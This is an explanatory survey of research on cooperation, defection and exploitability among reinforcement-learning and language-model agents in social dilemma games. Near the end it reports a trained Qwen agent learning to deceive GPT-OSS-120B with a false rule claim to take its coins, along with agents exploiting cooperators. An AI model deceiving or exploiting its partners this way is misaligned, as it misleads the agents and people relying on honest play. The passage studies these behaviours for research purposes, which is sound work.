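A contract can stop an agent from withholding reward once the work is done. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a rule for transferring rewards, which takes effect only if every agent accepts. With Foerster's payoffs, a contract could make any defector give the other player 1.5 points. A lone defector and a lone cooperator would then get −1.5 each, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

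Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the full state of a game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, selfish play leads to the highest total reward. The result holds for *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy at any point in the game. In Cleanup and Harvest, their training method came close to, or beat, a single controller trained to maximise total reward.

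Here the contract penalizes the defector, but only because the environment enforces it by changing agents' rewards directly, so no agent can break it. Enforcement also requires knowing who defected, which is harder when agents can't see one another's actions. And the proposer can keep the entire gain from the contract by offering the others no more than they would get without it.

The simplest way for a defector to avoid a contract is to refuse to sign it. One refusal cancels the contract for everybody, so a single hostile agent can leave the others in the original dilemma even if they all want the contract.

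## Are language-model agents that cooperate exploitable too?

Agents built from language models can also lose heavily to defectors. Their behaviour in a game depends on the model's *weights* (the numbers learned in training) and on the prompt, which describes the game and the agent's goal. A developer can change the prompt without retraining the model, so a model that cooperates under one prompt may defect under another.

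### Cooperation that partly ignores the partner

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested five commercial models in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p. Splitting the target equally takes 20 units from each player, which is worthwhile for the group only if p is above one half.

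When copies of the same model filled all six seats, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to prevent.

The researchers then placed one model with five scripted players that never contributed. One player can't reach the target alone, so everything the model contributed was wasted. The table separates what the model gave in the first six or seven rounds, while success still looked possible, from what it gave later, when the earlier rounds had made clear that the group would fail.

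| Model | Units given before | Units given after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

The first three models behaved like slow conditional cooperators. The other two gave away about three-quarters of their savings. The free riders gained nothing from this, so the test measures a cooperator's loss but not a defector's profit. The prompt also didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the late contributions.

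Part of this generosity depended on the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues told agents that only their own cash payoff mattered, Claude's contributions at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4, and Qwen's from 18.0 to 4.8, while Grok's barely changed. Removing moral language without stating a goal had little effect. The researchers tested the payoff instruction only among copies of the same model, so it is unclear whether it would reduce losses to free riders.

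### One defector in a group

Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, usually by contributing exactly 2 units each per round. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.

Suppose each player has given 18 units before the last round and p is 0.9. If everyone gives 2 more, each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing more, it has 22 left and the others have 20, but there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose everything. The defector's expected payoff is then 2.2, which is worse than the 20 it would have kept by cooperating but still higher than the others' expected payoff of 2.

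This can help the defector spread. Huynh and colleagues simulated players switching to models that earned more. In a population of six players, this favoured Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, the resulting groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, the same process favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

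Claude groups withstood a Qwen agent better because they contributed slightly more than necessary. Six agents contributing an average of 20.9 units each exceed the target by about 5 units, which is enough to cover one missed contribution of 2.

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) prompted five of 104 agents to defect in every round of a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the running payoffs. All the agents in a run used the same model. Cooperation fell from 95.4 to 83.0 per cent of moves with GPT-5.5, and from 77.9 to 65.4 per cent with GLM-4.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff fell by more than 30 per cent.

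The cooperation rates include the defectors' own moves. If every agent made the same number of moves, the other 99 GPT-5.5 agents still cooperated about 87 per cent of the time, 8 points less than before. Defectors made up less than 5 per cent of possible partners, so if agents met at random, retaliation against them would explain at most 5 points of that fall. Some ordinary agents had therefore probably started defecting on one another. The population averages don't show how much the planted defectors earned.

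### How models from different companies fared

Models given the same instructions can differ in how they treat cooperators and defectors. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered OpenAI and Google models into Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments alongside ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat. Each tournament began with two copies of each entrant. Over five phases, high-scoring entrants gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. After each round, a match had a fixed probability of ending, which the prompt stated.

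| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini: cooperation, final copies | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation, final copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6%, 3 | 85.2%, 2 |
| 25% | 87.1%, 2 | 76.8%, 2 |
| 75% | 95.7%, 0 | 2.2%, 16 |

Although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's play in the last tournament as unconditional cooperation, the model cooperated only about one time in six on the few occasions when a match continued after a partner had exploited it. Its main problem was that it cooperated first in matches that lasted 1.3 rounds on average, which usually left no time to retaliate. Tit-for-tat died out in the same phase for the same reason, so the result shows that conditional cooperation offers little protection in very short games.

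A further tournament added Claude 3 Haiku. The table shows how often each model cooperated immediately after one side had defected on the other.

| Model | After its partner exploited it | After it exploited its partner | Copies: start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 64.7% | 4 → 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 32.3% | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.9% | 4 → 6 |

Gemini was the least forgiving and the most likely to keep exploiting a cooperator, and it gained the most copies. But Claude was more forgiving than GPT-4o mini and still did better, so forgiveness alone doesn't explain the ranking. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and newer models have replaced all three, so these differences may not apply to the companies' current models.

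### What training does to cooperation

The clearest evidence about weights comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, published in November 2025. The researchers trained models on three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs match the running example, but the prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game, which makes it harder for a model to rely on what it has read about it.
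- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece, often different amounts to each player. If both claim all of an item, each gets half.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each before making their claims. They do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to the player who values them more.

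The researchers first trained the models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximised its own reward while playing copies of itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned to play greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, agents revealed their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

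The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent help or harm its partner depending on how well the agent has recently done. They ran groups of games with the same hands or item values and compared each result with the average of the others in its group to judge moves in games with long text. Half the training games were against earlier versions of the agent. The agent needed access to its partner's rewards only during training.

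The table gives average points per round for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over eight training runs. In Split No-Comm, simple code controls the cooperators and defectors, and the score for two cooperators follows from the rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors are models trained on their own reward.

| First agent | Second agent | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
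|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Defector | Defector | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator | Defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

In Trust-and-Split, a defector gains less than 1 point by exploiting a cooperator, while the cooperator loses 32. Against a defector, an Advantage Alignment agent does only slightly worse than it would by always defecting, and its partner earns more by cooperating with it than by defecting. However, Advantage Alignment agents exploit unconditional cooperators, especially in Split No-Comm.

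In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents earned 2.96 points a round with copies of themselves, close to the maximum of 3. Without the extra term for the partner's advantage, they earned 1, the score for constant defection. An untrained model played tit-for-tat in this game when prompted to. But prompting was a poor substitute for training in the other two games, where cooperation required more than copying a move and the prompted model didn't cooperate robustly.

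The researchers also ran the direct test of exploitability described earlier. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, and trained a Qwen agent against it in Trust-and-Split. The Qwen agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim and let it take the coins. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, another agent learned to exploit its opponent after about 150 steps. These models were gullible as well as generous, so making their cooperation depend on past defections might not have protected them.

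New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate and could not earn more by exploiting them. However, the Advantage Alignment training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, produced malformed text. A developer would therefore have to test each trained agent.

### Populations that copy successful agents

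A population's behaviour can change as successful prompts spread, even if the weights never change. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this in the Donor Game, where one agent gives up some of its resources and the other agent receives twice that amount. Donors saw how generous the recipient had recently been. After 12 rounds, the richest six of 12 agents survived, and the prompts for six new agents included the survivors' strategies.

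Over ten such generations, cooperation grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. Cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, first-generation agents donated at least 50 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. The same weights and starting prompt could therefore lead to very different levels of cooperation. Each population contained only one model and no planted defectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cooperative groups could resist an outsider.

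Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which were then turned into code. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies scored 3.00 points a round with one another. They scored 1.55 against aggressive strategies, which scored 2.09. The aggressive strategies harmed their partners but also scored less than they would have by cooperating.

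But two aggressive strategies earned 1.81 each, so aggression was the better reply to aggression. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 in which successful strategies replaced others. When two-thirds of the strategies were aggressive at the start, aggressive strategies took over in 66 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and 36 per cent with Claude. They did not mix the two models.

A later paper, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did mix models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. In a simulation, 512 users tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows the share of users with the Collective attitude after 2,000 generations, followed by welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best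 (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40%, 65% | 11%, 4% |
| Collective risk | 18%, 57% | 9%, 23% |
| Shared resource | 56%, 91% | 19%, 15% |

In small groups, some cooperators happen to meet only one another and do very well, so others copy them. This rarely happens in groups of 64. The strategies also saw only how many players had cooperated, not who, so they could not punish a defector without withdrawing cooperation from everyone. The study contained no planted permanent defectors, but the Selfish strategies came close, cooperating in only 8 to 14 per cent of the situations the researchers tested in the public goods game.

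### Are copies of one model a homogeneous population?

Copies of one model share the same weights, so they resemble a homogeneous population and can all make the same mistake at once. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, groups of six Qwen agents reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, because nearly all of them stopped contributing in the last round. If each had repeated its previous move instead, every group would have succeeded. Good results among copies can also hide a weakness, as they can with uniform training. This happened with Gemini, whose weakness was hidden until a Qwen agent joined.

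However, identical weights don't guarantee identical policies. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated in 68 per cent of the tested situations with a Collective prompt and 8 per cent with a Selfish one. A population of copies of one model can therefore behave heterogeneously if users give the copies conflicting goals.

A language model can also adapt within a conversation, because it reads the history of the game before each move. Even if it has never played against a defector, it may have learned about retaliation from text. In the tests with scripted partners who always gave the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in each model's contributions, except Grok's. Yet none of the five models consistently chose the best response.

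Adapting to a partner can also make an agent exploitable. GPT-OSS-120B changed its claims in response to its partner's messages, which let the Qwen agent mislead it. Copies with the same weights and prompt would probably respond similarly to the same false claim, so an adversary that learned to exploit one copy could try the method on the others.
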